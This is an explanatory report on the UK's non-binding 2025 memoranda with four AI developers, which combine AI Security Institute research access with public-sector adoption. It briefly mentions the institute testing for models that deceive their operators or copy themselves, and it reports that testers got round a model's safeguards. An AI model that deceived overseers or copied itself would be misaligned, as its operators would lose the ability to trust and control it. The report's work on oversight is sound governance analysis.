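# UK government memoranda with AI companies that combine security research, public-service adoption and investment

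## The AI Security Institute and the policy behind the memoranda

In 2025 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed memoranda of understanding with four AI developers: Anthropic in February, Cohere in June, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. The memoranda are statements of shared intent with no legal force. Each covers plans to use the company's products in public services and research cooperation with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. Some also cover data centres or laboratories. The department was therefore promoting companies whose models its own institute was assessing, and critics and defenders disagree about whether the promotion can distort the assessments.

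Anthropic, an American company, makes the Claude models. Former OpenAI executives, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded it in 2021. OpenAI, also American, makes ChatGPT. Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, built AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures. Cohere is a Canadian company that sells language models mainly to businesses and governments.

### What the institute does

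The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023 and funded with an initial £100 million. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to the House of Lords, then technology secretary Donelan (2023) wrote that Sunak had announced the institute on 26 October 2023. It opened on 2 November, as the first international AI safety summit closed at Bletchley Park. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

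The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out the institute's mission, which was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. Ministers gave two reasons for creating a public body. Companies did most of the testing of the most advanced models themselves, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests, such as whether a model helps someone build a weapon, also require secret knowledge that only governments hold. Ministers wanted evaluations "independent of commercial pressures", an aim that is relevant to the later commercial agreements.

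The paper gave the institute three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic research on AI safety, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. Early evaluations were to cover four areas:

- dual-use capabilities, such as help with cyber-attacks or with chemical and biological weapons;
- effects on society, including biased outputs, manipulation and harm to democratic institutions;
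- the strength of a system's safeguards against people trying to break them;
- loss of control, for instance a model that deceives its operators or copies itself.

Some of this work involves testing models before companies release them, and some informs advice to the rest of government. In June 2026 a minister told the Lords that the institute had tested two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, before their launch, and that the government had then worked with the National Cyber Security Centre on guidance for companies and regulators (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people who came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

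The institute does not pass or fail the systems it evaluates. In the founding paper, the UK government said it would not declare any system "safe" and was not responsible for release decisions. techUK (2024), the technology industry's trade association, told its members that the institute is not a regulator and that the developer decides whether to release a system.

### What it cannot do

The institute also has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so it can examine one only while the company agrees. Its founders wrote that its research would depend on access to frontier systems, and they hoped to carry over the leading companies' pledge to give the Taskforce "priority access".

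Ministers have several times seemed about to change this. In January 2025 the Labour government said that it intended to make the institute a statutory body, meaning one that Parliament creates by legislation, and to consult on a law covering the most powerful models. Statutory status would have given the institute a firmer legal basis, though not necessarily any power over companies. By the summer the government sounded less committed. When an MP asked whether the technology secretary planned to give the institute statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark (2025) replied in the written answer *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems "at the point of use". In October Baroness Lloyd (2025) gave much the same reply to a peer who asked about binding regulatory functions, in an answer also titled *AI Security Institute*.

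Regulation at the point of use applies to what someone does with a model. Lloyd's examples were data protection, competition and equality law. An employer that screens applicants with a chatbot has to obey equality law, but this gives officials no right to inspect the underlying model before it goes on sale. In the June 2026 debate, one peer said that the institute had found ways round the safeguards of Anthropic's models and that the company had released Fable regardless, and asked for a power to delay or prevent such launches. In the exchange that Hansard prints, the minister again pointed to sector regulators.

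In the autumn, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), and the government tabled a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in a hostile opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the clause as giving very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms, including developers whose models an energy company or data centre relies on. Even on that reading, the clause was still a proposal and concerned critical suppliers. More than three weeks later, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, still described the institute as having no power to compel and relying on the laboratories' goodwill.

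### A department with two jobs

Besides its safety work, the Taskforce was originally supposed to identify new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthen the UK's own capabilities. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, an article for the civil service's trade press, that those two jobs stayed in DSIT as policy functions when the Taskforce became the institute. This separated assessment from promotion in 2023, but only at the level of teams. Throughout 2025 the institute was a directorate of DSIT with no legal identity of its own, and the officials pursuing AI adoption answered to the same secretary of state. This arrangement lasted until the government abolished DSIT in July 2026.

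Ministers saw no contradiction between making AI safer and adopting it more widely. In the founding paper, the UK government had already argued that safer AI would "pave the way for increased adoption". The same idea appears throughout the document that set the memoranda's purpose.

### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

Peter Kyle, technology secretary from July 2024, commissioned the technology investor Matt Clifford to write a national plan for AI. The UK government published his *AI Opportunities Action Plan* on 13 January 2025. It makes 50 recommendations under three goals, and the aims of the memoranda closely follow these goals.

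One goal was to build the very large data centres needed to train and run advanced models, which in Britain wait a long time for planning permission and a connection to the electricity grid. Clifford proposed AI Growth Zones, areas that the government designates for data-centre building, with better access to power and help with planning approvals. Ministers agreed to them in a companion paper, the UK government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). The first was to be at Culham in Oxfordshire, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, where the government wanted a private partner to build 100 megawatts of capacity and later as much as 500. A year later, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan One Year On* listed five zones and reported that the government had met 38 of the 50 actions.

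Clifford also wanted the state to "scan, pilot, scale" when adopting AI, which meant finding out what the technology can do, trying it cheaply, and then spreading what works across public services. For the first step, he recommended two-way partnerships with AI vendors, in which officials would meet product teams, hear about coming releases and describe the problems they wanted solved. He also urged government to become a "great customer", with quicker purchasing for small trials. A memorandum with an AI company is close to what he recommended.

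The last goal was domestic capability, under the slogan "an AI maker, not an AI taker". Clifford argued that Britain needed national champions at the frontier of AI and should be "the best state partner" to those building frontier AI. Ministers responded with a new team, soon called the Sovereign AI unit, to form partnerships with AI companies. In its response, the government said the unit could offer partners support through the Growth Zones, public data sets, help moving researchers to Britain, and introductions to the national security community.

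The four memoranda do not obviously fit this last goal. Three of the signatories have their headquarters abroad, and the fourth belongs to Google. Clifford took a broad view of what is British, counting DeepMind as a local winner and listing the London offices of OpenAI and Anthropic among the country's strengths. But an agreement to use an American company's model in public services still leaves the UK a taker, though one with closer ties to the company. It helps to produce makers only if the company also builds, hires or shares knowledge in Britain.

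Clifford's plan also covered the institute, under the heading of foundations. He recommended that the government keep funding it and described its pre-deployment testing as a growing source of international influence. Any new law on frontier models, he wrote, should make it a top priority to preserve the "capability, trust and collaboration" that the institute had built up. The collaboration is presumably with the developers that give it access, so he seems to have been advising that legislation avoid alienating them.

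### 13 and 14 February 2025

Kyle and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the first memorandum on 13 February 2025. The next day, at the Munich Security Conference, Kyle renamed the institute. DSIT announced both in one press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

The institute would get a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on matters such as fraud and AI-made images of child sexual abuse. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Yet Kyle also said that its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. They were mostly right, since the founding paper had covered weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control. But the paper had also included biased outputs and discrimination in one of the four priority areas, so dropping them narrowed the institute's work.

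Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained himself in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee. He wrote that other parts of his department would deal with bias, while the institute would keep studying possible dangers from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. He had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any source, "open or closed".

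The change looked larger from outside government. Fortune's headline was *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025), and Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* took the new name as a hint that Britain would follow the United States towards innovation with little regulation. The timing encouraged that reading. BusinessCloud noted that in the same week the UK had joined the US in refusing to sign an international declaration on AI backed by 60 countries. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) instead criticised the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and warned about the risks of putting frontier models to military use. The headlines overstated the move away from safety, because the UK institute continued to test models for dangerous capabilities before release.

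The press release's pairing of the new name with the Anthropic agreement matters more for the question of conflict than the name itself, which got most of the attention. DSIT credited the agreement to the Sovereign AI unit, the team ministers had promised a month earlier to support national champions. Amodei said he looked forward to exploring how Claude could help government agencies, and that Anthropic would continue to work with the institute "to research and evaluate AI capabilities". He was speaking both as a would-be supplier and as the head of a company under assessment, and nobody involved seems to have seen a problem with this. The department said it would seek further agreements with leading AI companies.

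### What a memorandum of understanding is

British departments sign memoranda with one another because they are all parts of the Crown and cannot contract with each other. They sign them with foreign governments when neither side wants a treaty. When a department signs a memorandum with a company, the two could make an ordinary contract but choose not to.

A contract in English law requires both sides to intend to create legal relations, and the parties to these memoranda expressly deny that intention. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) ends by stating that it is "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements", and it leaves future procurement decisions open. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* ends with the same wording. The department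 therefore cannot sue if the company does nothing, and the company has no claim if the department buys from a rival. Officials still need a separate contract to buy anything, and procurement law generally requires them to open larger purchases to competition.

The clearest official explanation of why governments sign such memoranda comes from Australia, which signed its own with Anthropic in 2026. The Australian Government describes them as high-level arrangements that "set expectations", signal an intent to collaborate and build relationships, and it hopes they will attract investment and improve safety. A memorandum also needs no tender or agreed price, which is convenient when the product may be out of date in six months, and it gives both sides something to announce. OpenAI calls the contents of its British memorandum "non-binding commitments to explore". Engadget's *OpenAI is getting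 closer with the UK government* remarks that the partnership sounds nice for elected officials but binds nobody, so ministers could still take a deal on Claude if Anthropic offered one.

Like the commercial commitments, the research commitments in each memorandum are not legally binding. A company that has agreed to work with the institute can stop sharing its models at any time unless a separate agreement requires it to continue.

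## What the four memoranda say

Each of the four memoranda is under a thousand words and contains general remarks on how much AI could change, a list of areas where the two sides hope to cooperate, and a disclaimer. The areas overlap, but the wording varies considerably between companies, most of all in the parts about the AI Security Institute.

The UK has signed other AI memoranda besides these four. In March 2026 a parliamentarian asked how many of the department's agreements were with companies based in Britain. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Government Departments*, named five partners, the four companies here and the American chip maker NVIDIA, but did not say how many were British. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and NVIDIA on AI and Advanced Connectivity* (2025) is about AI in telecoms networks and, unlike the other four, has no clause on the institute.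 In June 2026 ministers signed a memorandum with a voice-AI company, the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and ElevenLabs on AI opportunities* (2026). Like the four here, it combines several areas, with sections on public services, institute research and skills.

### The texts side by side

Anthropic's memorandum came first. The department then published the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025), and OpenAI's memorandum came third. The last and longest is the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025).

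| | Anthropic | Cohere | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Signed 13 February 2025 | Published 16 June 2025 | Signed and published 21 July 2025 | Published 11 December 2025 |
| Signatories | Peter Kyle, Dario Amodei | No names in the text | No names in the text; Peter Kyle and Sam Altman, according to the press release | Liz Kendall, Demis Hassabis |
| Term | None | None | None | 36 months from the last signature |
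| Adoption | Exploring AI tools that help citizens use government information and services online | "Will partner to explore" AI tools throughout government; a separate section on defence | "Will collaborate to identify" uses in government and the private sector | "Will explore" a Gemini for Government offer; "will seek to develop" a Gemini for England's curriculum |
| Investment or infrastructure | Intention to explore securing the AI supply chain and "future infrastructure" | None | Will identify routes to the government's infrastructure priorities; may explore a part in AI Growth Zones | No data centres; support for launching automated laboratories |
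| Institute | "Will continue their research collaboration" | "May include exploring research collaborations" | "May include expanding the existing partnership", with a new information-sharing programme | "Priority technical access to its frontier models", information exchange, joint research |
| Disclaimers | Not legally binding; procurement stays open | Not legally binding; procurement stays open | Not legally binding; procurement stays open | Not legally binding; no advantage in competitions; no financial commitments; terms on data and conflicts of interest |

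The names of OpenAI's signatories come from the UK government's press release, *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*. Nobody from the institute appears as a signatory to any of the four memoranda, so the secretary of state signed for its researchers as well as for the officials who wanted to use the models.

Only the Google DeepMind memorandum identifies the parties in legal form. They are the secretary of state, acting on behalf of the Crown, and Google LLC of Mountain View, California, which the memorandum then calls "Google DeepMind". The UK government's press release, *AI to accelerate national renewal and growth*, had described the partner as "British-founded". Google LLC, which agreed to open its models to the institute, also sells cloud services, and the section on adoption mentions Google Cloud by name.

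The same memorandum is the only one of the four with an end date. It runs for 36 months from signature, to about December 2028. The department that signed it ceased to exist about seven months after signature. None of the four has a clause on ending the arrangement early.

### How firm the verbs are

Nobody can enforce a memorandum, so the verbs are the best guide to how much each side meant to promise. In *'Good' or 'bad' practices on the types of provisions*, Hill (2024), a treaty lawyer and consultant to the Foreign Office, recommends that non-binding documents between states use "will" where a treaty would use "shall", so that a clause expresses an intention and not an obligation. The advice applies to companies only by analogy, but the memoranda follow the same convention. "Shall" occurs only in Google DeepMind's terms on data protection, where the law would apply anyway.

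The strongest verb in the four memoranda is "will", and all of them use it often. How firm a promise is depends on the words that follow. In the firmest, a company undertakes to do something that an outsider could check. For example, Cohere "will provide fellows with access" to its latest models under two government fellowship schemes, one that teaches AI skills to researchers in other fields and one that brings AI researchers from overseas. British scientists "will receive priority access" to Google DeepMind's research tools.

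Far more often, "will" commits the two sides only to look into something, as in "will partner to explore" or "will collaborate to identify". They could meet either commitment by holding a couple of meetings. Anthropic's further plans are a little weaker, because the parties only "intend" to explore them. The weakest clauses use "may include" or "might include", which leaves even the topics of discussion undecided.

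Nearly all the adoption clauses are promises to explore. Anthropic's is the narrowest, covering only how citizens reach government information and services online, and describes this in the present tense, as work already under way. Cohere's extends to tools for civil servants across government and mentions two teams that might pilot them, the Government Digital Service and the Incubator for AI, a group of engineers who build AI tools for departments. OpenAI's also covers the private sector and lists justice, defence and security, and education technology as possible areas.

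The first three memoranda do not name a product for the government to adopt. The one with Anthropic refers to "advanced AI tools", which Anthropic's own announcement replaced with Claude. Google DeepMind's memorandum does name a product. It says the company and Google Cloud "will explore" an offer called Gemini for Government, named after Google's main family of models, and that the company will try to build a version of Gemini around the national curriculum for England. These are still weak commitments, but an "offer" to departments is a sales proposal, and nothing in the earlier three memoranda comes as close to one.

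Some of this exploration concerned products that public bodies already had. Swindon Borough Council was using Claude to turn complex documents into versions that people with learning disabilities could follow. OpenAI (2025) noted that its models already ran parts of Humphrey, a set of AI tools for civil servants, including one that sorts the public's responses to consultations. By December the Incubator for AI was trying out Extract, which uses Gemini to convert old planning documents into digital data. Government use of these companies' models therefore did not begin with the memoranda, and not every later use should be credited to them.

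The press releases overstate what OpenAI agreed to and understate Google DeepMind's safety commitments. According to the OpenAI release, the company "will" share more technical information with the institute, but the memorandum has only "may include". Kyle said that the partnership would drive investment in infrastructure and create high-paid jobs, but the words "investment" and "jobs" do not appear in the memorandum. The Google DeepMind release covers joint research with the institute but omits the priority access to frontier models, which is the strongest promise to the institute in any of the four memoranda.

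### The clauses on the institute

Anthropic and the department "will continue their research collaboration", through the company's partnership with the institute, to understand what AI systems can do and what security risks they carry. This is a firm commitment, but only to continue existing work, and it adds no new access or new kind of work. The parties will work to reduce the risks "to enable the significant AI opportunities", a purpose that echoes the institute's founding paper.

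Cohere and the government will work together on the science and standards of AI security, which "may include exploring" research with the institute. Possible topics are society's resilience to AI, the capabilities and risks of new models, and technical safeguards. This is a much weaker commitment to the body that tests models for danger than Cohere made to the fellowships' visiting researchers, who were promised its best models outright. The most likely explanation is that the other three companies already worked with the institute and could agree to continue or expand that work, whereas the UK government's text with Cohere mentions no existing partnership.

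The OpenAI memorandum uses similarly weak wording for a more ambitious proposal. It says the company and the government will collaborate to improve understanding of capabilities and risks, which "may include" expanding the partnership with the institute through a new "technical information sharing programme". This would not necessarily give the institute access to models, because a developer can share its own test results and forecasts without letting outsiders run the model to check them. The programme would be most useful alongside outside testing and would be a poor substitute for it. The clause does not specify whether the parties intended it to supplement testing or replace it.

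Google DeepMind's clause goes furthest, stating its commitments without "may". The company "will deepen its work" with the institute by exchanging technical information, including indicators of accelerating AI progress, economic effects and new security risks. The two will also do joint research, "with Google DeepMind providing AISI with priority technical access to its frontier models".

The UK government's text does not define "priority technical access". "Priority" could mean earlier than the public, earlier than other governments, or merely a quick reply to requests. "Technical" could cover anything from an ordinary account with higher usage limits to a version of the model without its safeguards, which testers need to find out what the underlying model can do. Leading companies had used similar wording in 2023, when they promised the institute's predecessor "priority access". The wording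 also ties the access to joint research. On a strict reading, Google DeepMind offered its models for studies that the two sides carry out together, not for tests that the institute designs alone. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) describes a separate research memorandum between the company and the institute, but that one is also about collaboration.

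None of the four memoranda covers testing models before release, the work for which the institute is best known. No company agreed in them to submit a model by a certain date, wait for results, or fix what the testers found. The institute carried out its pre-release tests under other arrangements.

The 2026 ElevenLabs memorandum shows that this kind of document can be specific. It lists studies for the institute and the company to pursue, such as one on whether people can recognise an AI-generated voice. Being specific may have been easier here because the subject is much smaller and less sensitive than the dangerous capabilities of a frontier model.

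### Data centres, laboratories and talent

The four memoranda differ in their terms, and they do not all give a company a way into government in return for data centres and access to models. Only OpenAI's mentions AI Growth Zones, and its commitment is weak. OpenAI "will work with DSIT to identify potential routes" to the infrastructure goals of the AI Opportunities Action Plan, and this "may include exploring" the company's participation in the zones. The same section mentions strengthening Britain's capacity for "training, evaluating, and deploying" new models, which places evaluation alongside training and deployment as a use of computing power.

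Anthropic's memorandum has a single line on the subject, which lists "securing the supply chain for advanced AI and the UK's future infrastructure" among the things to explore. This could refer to data centres, chips, energy or cyber-security, and the parties did not elaborate. They were more specific about how the government would use Anthropic's Economic Index, which contains data on how people use the company's models. The government would draw on it to study how AI is entering the economy and to inform policy. Officials who rely on the index would be learning about AI's economic effects from a company that sells AI. The memorandum does not raise this as a concern, and the data may well be hard to get elsewhere.

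Cohere's memorandum has no infrastructure clause. It covers talent, mainly the two fellowship schemes, and defence, where the company and the government will exchange good practice and look for ways to support "ambitious, safe, and responsible adoption". Their defence work "might include" training and "informing the development of policy positions", so a company that hopes to sell to the armed forces could have a say in policy on how they use AI. "Might include" is some of the weakest wording in the four memoranda, and governments normally consult defence suppliers. But this is the only clause in which a company might help to make policy on adopting products like its own.

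Google DeepMind's memorandum is about science. The two sides will "support the launch of automated R&D and lab facilities in the UK", meaning laboratories where robots and AI run many of the experiments. In *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government to support prosperity and security* (Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the company gives a more definite plan. It would open a materials science laboratory in 2026, where robots would make and measure hundreds of materials a day, partly to find better superconductors. The memorandum includes none of this detail and does not commit the company to building anything.

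The scientists' tools include AlphaGenome, which helps interpret DNA; WeatherNext, a set of weather-forecasting models; AlphaEvolve, which designs algorithms; and an "AI co-scientist" that proposes hypotheses. Officials added in the press release that the department and the company would "now work together to determine priority access", so they announced the access before deciding who would get it. The company will also help the government identify which research data to prepare for use with AI, for example in fusion energy.

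In the same release, the UK government mentioned a £5 billion Google investment in AI infrastructure and research. Google had announced the investment months earlier, and the memorandum does not mention it. The wording of OpenAI's memorandum gives some support to the conflict-of-interest argument that officials treated a company leniently in return for data centres. Anthropic's gives a little, and Cohere's and Google DeepMind's give none. For those two companies, any commercial pressure would have to come from the hope of adoption, research and jobs, or from deals outside the memoranda.

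### The disclaimers

The department included a statement in all four memoranda that the document is not legally binding. Such a statement is the usual protection against a court treating a memorandum as a contract, which can happen in English law even if the document is titled "memorandum of understanding". Moore Barlow's *Lessons from Sundorne Products v Geminor*, a law firm's note, describes two waste companies that wrote a memorandum for a joint bid to a council, did not state that it was non-binding, and started work under it. When they fell out, the judge found that the memorandum "actually constituted a contract in and of itself", and Geminor owed Sundorne some £800,000.

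The wording on procurement is less tidy. The Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda state that the document "does not prejudice against future procurement decisions". Taken literally, that rules out harming a later purchase but not helping one. The Cohere memorandum omits "against", which presumably gives the meaning officials had always intended, that the memorandum leaves later decisions open. None of the three states plainly that the company will gain no advantage from having signed.

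The Google DeepMind memorandum says that taking part "will neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company or its affiliates in any competitive process, and that the department intends to follow procurement law. Including affiliates is sensible because Google Cloud is a party to the Gemini offer. For purchases made without a competition, the only relevant assurance is the department's stated intention to follow the law. The memorandum is also not binding, so a competitor who suspected favouritism would have to rely on procurement law itself, just as it would if the memorandum did not exist. A nearby passage contains the only mention of organisational conflicts of interest in the four texts.

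The Google DeepMind memorandum is also the only one to exclude financial commitments. The other three do not deal with money. A minister later told Parliament in a written answer, *OpenAI* (Narayan, 2025), that the OpenAI memorandum did not commit the government to any expenditure or give the company access to public data. The lack of an explicit exclusion in the memorandum hardly matters in law, but it was politically careless. In the OpenAI press release, the UK government had mentioned the partnership alongside a fund of up to £500 million for sovereign AI, to be spent partly on "partnering with world leading companies like OpenAI", and a reader could fairly have wondered whether OpenAI would receive some of the money.

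Data was more contentious. Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government's OpenAI deal* reported that Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, had called the OpenAI memorandum "very thin on detail". She wanted to know what public data the company could use for training and whether that data would stay in the UK. The department replied that the partnership gave OpenAI no access to government datasets. Five months later, the Google DeepMind memorandum included a paragraph on data, which requires compliance with UK privacy law and a separate agreement before either side processes personal data for the other. The complaints may have prompted this paragraph, or Google's lawyers may have asked for fuller terms. Such terms did not become standard, because the ElevenLabs memorandum of June 2026 went back to the two-sentence disclaimer of 2025.

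### What none of the texts contains

The memoranda contain no rule on publishing findings. If the institute discovers a serious weakness in a model that a department is about to adopt, the memoranda do not settle whether it may publish the finding, whether the company may see a draft or ask for cuts, or whether the institute must tell the department. Google DeepMind's separate research agreement mentions joint publications, but those are papers that both sides have chosen to release.

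None of the four memoranda prevents the same official from negotiating a pilot with a company and discussing its test results. The department may have had internal rules about this, but the memoranda mention none, and the companies did not agree to respect any.

The memoranda also lack measures of success. Computing complained that the OpenAI memorandum had no targets or metrics, and linked this to its voluntary status, but a non-binding document can still contain a deadline. Hill's examples include a memorandum whose signatories intended to meet within sixty days and agree an action plan with timetables. The department could have agreed something similar with any of the four companies, or at least set a date for a progress report. Without such a date, it is hard to tell whether a memorandum has failed. UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reported that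 the department had run no trials under the agreement, but officials had not broken any promise, because they had only undertaken to look for opportunities.

Finally, none of the memoranda makes one clause depend on another. The government did not make adopting a company's products conditional on the institute being able to examine its models, and no company made its cooperation with the institute conditional on winning public business. The closest thing to a condition applies to the products themselves. OpenAI and the department may explore using AI "in line with the UK's safety standards and guidelines", and the curriculum version of Gemini is supposed to meet the government's expectations for safety in education. Neither clause gives the institute a role in deciding whether a product meets the standard. Under the wording, Google could cut off the institute's access to its models and still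 offer Gemini to departments, and a department could buy Gemini without asking what the institute had found.

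## What counts as bundling, and the case for it

People who say that a memorandum ties safety research to commerce may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence. They may mean that both subjects merely appear in the same document, that negotiators traded one for the other, or that one promise lapses if a party breaks the other.

*Bundling* here means putting research cooperation and commercial cooperation with one company into one agreement. Anyone can check for it by reading the text.

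*Linkage* happens during the negotiation, when movement on one matter affects what a side offers on the other. For example, an official might hint that a pilot in a government department would go more smoothly if the institute got the next model a month before launch. The published text may show no trace of this, so proof would have to come from drafts, emails, minutes or people who were present.

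*Conditionality*, the strongest form of linkage, makes one promise depend on the performance of another. It usually shows in phrases such as "provided that" or "subject to". The two sides could also have an unwritten understanding, and then the best evidence would be behaviour, such as a company withholding a model after losing a contract and giving the loss as its reason.

Scholars of international negotiation make slightly different distinctions. *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast, 2012) defines issue linkage as "the simultaneous negotiation of multiple issues for joint settlement". *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations* (Conconi and Perroni, 2000) models a stricter rule called tie-in, under which any agreement has to cover several subjects. Tie-in differs from conditionality, which governs what the parties must do after they sign.

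### What the record establishes

For the four memoranda, the public record establishes bundling, which is plain from the texts, and nothing stronger.

Joint negotiation in Poast's sense is likely, since one department was responsible for every clause. Hassabis and colleagues presented Google DeepMind's work on science, schools, public services and institute research as a single partnership, and offered it as a "blueprint for other countries". But the institute's staff could have written their clause separately and sent it to be added. They may have done this with Anthropic's clause, since it only continues existing research.

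Nothing the government or the companies have published shows that commercial terms were traded for promises to the institute. If they had been, the companies that got the most commercially might be expected to have promised the institute the most. Google DeepMind fits that pattern, but the others do not. OpenAI got a clause on AI Growth Zones and Cohere got one on defence, yet both made weaker promises to the institute than Anthropic, which got neither. Four cases cannot settle the matter, and the companies started from different positions, but the commercial terms do not appear to have depended on what each company promised the institute.

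In its memorandum, Google DeepMind commits to supporting the US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal, an agreement between the two governments on science and technology, "including through the initiatives set out in this MoU". Those initiatives include the institute's access to models. On paper, the access therefore supports a diplomatic agreement as well as a departmental one, although neither depends on the other.

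None of the four texts contains a conditional clause, and later events do not show that the commitments were conditional. Anthropic says its selection to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, builds on the memorandum, but this shows only that the selection came after the memorandum. The institute temporarily lost early access to some American models in September 2026, but that would be evidence of conditionality only if somebody had tied the access to a commercial promise.

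### The theory of issue linkage

The theory behind bundling comes from the study of negotiations between states, where linking issues had a poor reputation. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that most well-publicised proposals for linkage seemed to come from countries trying to use their bargaining power on one issue to get their way on others. They added a more benign motive from the economics of exchange. Two governments can both gain by swapping concessions if each values what it receives more than what it gives up.

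Willett (1980) stated in *Some Aspects of the Public-Choice Approach to International Economic Relations* that linking issues helps when they have "offsetting distributional patterns", so that the side that loses on one gains on the other, and when "direct side payments are not feasible". If the winner on each issue could pay the loser, the parties could settle each issue separately.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that early access to a company's models brings the government a gain of 6 and the company a loss of 3, from staff time and the risk of a leak or an embarrassing finding. Talks about deploying the models in public services bring the company a gain of 5 and the government a loss of 2.

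| Invented values | Government | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Model access alone | +6 | −3 |
| Deployment talks alone | −2 | +5 |
| Both together | +4 | +2 |

The company will not give access for nothing, because that would leave it 3 worse off, and the government will not hold the talks for nothing, because that would leave it 2 worse off. If they agree to do both, the government ends up 4 better off and the company 2 better off.

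In principle they could do this with money. The government could pay the company 4 for access, or the company could pay the government 3 for the talks, and either payment would leave both sides better off. But a company that paid a ministry for meetings about selling to it would look corrupt, and a government that paid one developer for permission to inspect its models could expect all the others to ask for payment too. Willett was writing about states, but his condition about side payments holds reasonably well here.

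The result depends heavily on the numbers. If the company already wanted outside testing and lost nothing by giving access, it would probably agree without the talks, and the government would have given up 2 for no reason. A package can also become too large. Suppose the company asks for a further privilege worth 1 to the company that leaves the government 5 worse off. The government would then be 1 worse off overall and should refuse the whole package, including the access it wanted.

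Sebenius (1983) writes in *Negotiation arithmetic* that adding an issue can create or widen the range of deals that both sides would accept, but can also shrink or destroy that range. It can also let the stronger side take a one-sided gain. He warns that in practice, transaction costs, missing information and unforeseen connections between the issues may upset the calculation.

Later work gives some support to the optimistic view. In a formal model of two players bargaining over two issues, McKibben shows that the more the issues offset each other, the more likely the players are to reveal their interests truthfully. By that reasoning, a company that openly wants public-sector customers and a government that openly wants model access should bargain more easily than two sides guessing at each other's aims.

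Musgrave (2010), in *Entangling Alliances*, objects that much of this literature assumes bargaining between equals who seek the national interest. His main example is Richard Nixon, whose administration made Japan restrict its textile exports by linking them to the return of Okinawa, then under American occupation. Nixon refused to use the similar leverage he had over Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea, whose textile exports posed a comparable threat. Musgrave concludes that the person who controls the agenda uses or blocks linkage as it suits him.

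His model has a president, a Congress and a foreign government. Each of two policies lies on a line from 0, which the foreign government wants, to 1, which Congress wants. The president wants ½. One policy is now at ¾, and Congress vetoes any reduction. The other is at ¼, and the foreign government vetoes any increase. Neither policy can be changed alone. A package that sets both at ½ brings Congress and the foreign government each a little closer to what they want overall, and gives the president exactly what he wants on both.

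"Government" in the invented example also covers several parties. The institute receives most of the 6, while the officials who run the talks bear the 2. The secretary of state decides what goes into the package and signs for all of them. He could agree to a package that benefits the department as a whole but gives the institute little, or one that gives the institute a lot but leaves officials who would rather have talked to a different supplier worse off.

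How often linkage works is less certain than the theory suggests. Poast noted that, beyond a few case studies, there was no direct and systematic evidence that it makes agreement more likely, and he assembled data on failed alliance talks to test the claim. According to Musgrave's account of the research up to 2010, Poast's earlier papers found substantial effects in alliance and trade negotiations, but a study of sovereign debt found little sign that creditors get repaid by threatening trade retaliation. All of this research concerns states, so its findings may not apply to a memorandum between a ministry and a software company.

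### What the institute could gain

The best argument for bundling starts from the AI Security Institute's lack of legal power. In a September 2025 post about testing safeguards, the institute wrote that its work had benefited from Anthropic and OpenAI "providing us with the in-depth model access necessary", including non-public tools and details of safeguards. The institute calls these collaborations voluntary, so a company needs some reason to continue them.

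The institute can offer companies skilled testers and access to the government's secret knowledge about weapons and cyber-attacks. But companies can also choose private testers and agree terms with them. Isaac and Larter list Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the external groups that test Google DeepMind's models.

The department can offer AI companies more than the institute can, including a minister's time, introductions across Whitehall and a chance to show what a product does. It was going to offer these things anyway, so a defender of the memoranda can fairly ask why it shouldn't get something for safety research in return. Bundling also brings the research to the attention of the people who run the company. Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed documents that mention the institute, and an employee who later refuses its researchers access to a model has to take that into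 account.

Using one channel for everything should also save effort. The same lawyers can clear one text, and officials who hear about a coming product while discussing deployment can tell the institute to prepare for it. The vagueness of the memoranda isn't necessarily a fault either. Willett argued that states sometimes cooperate better through general principles and informal discussion than through detailed formal agreements, though he was writing about exchange rates.

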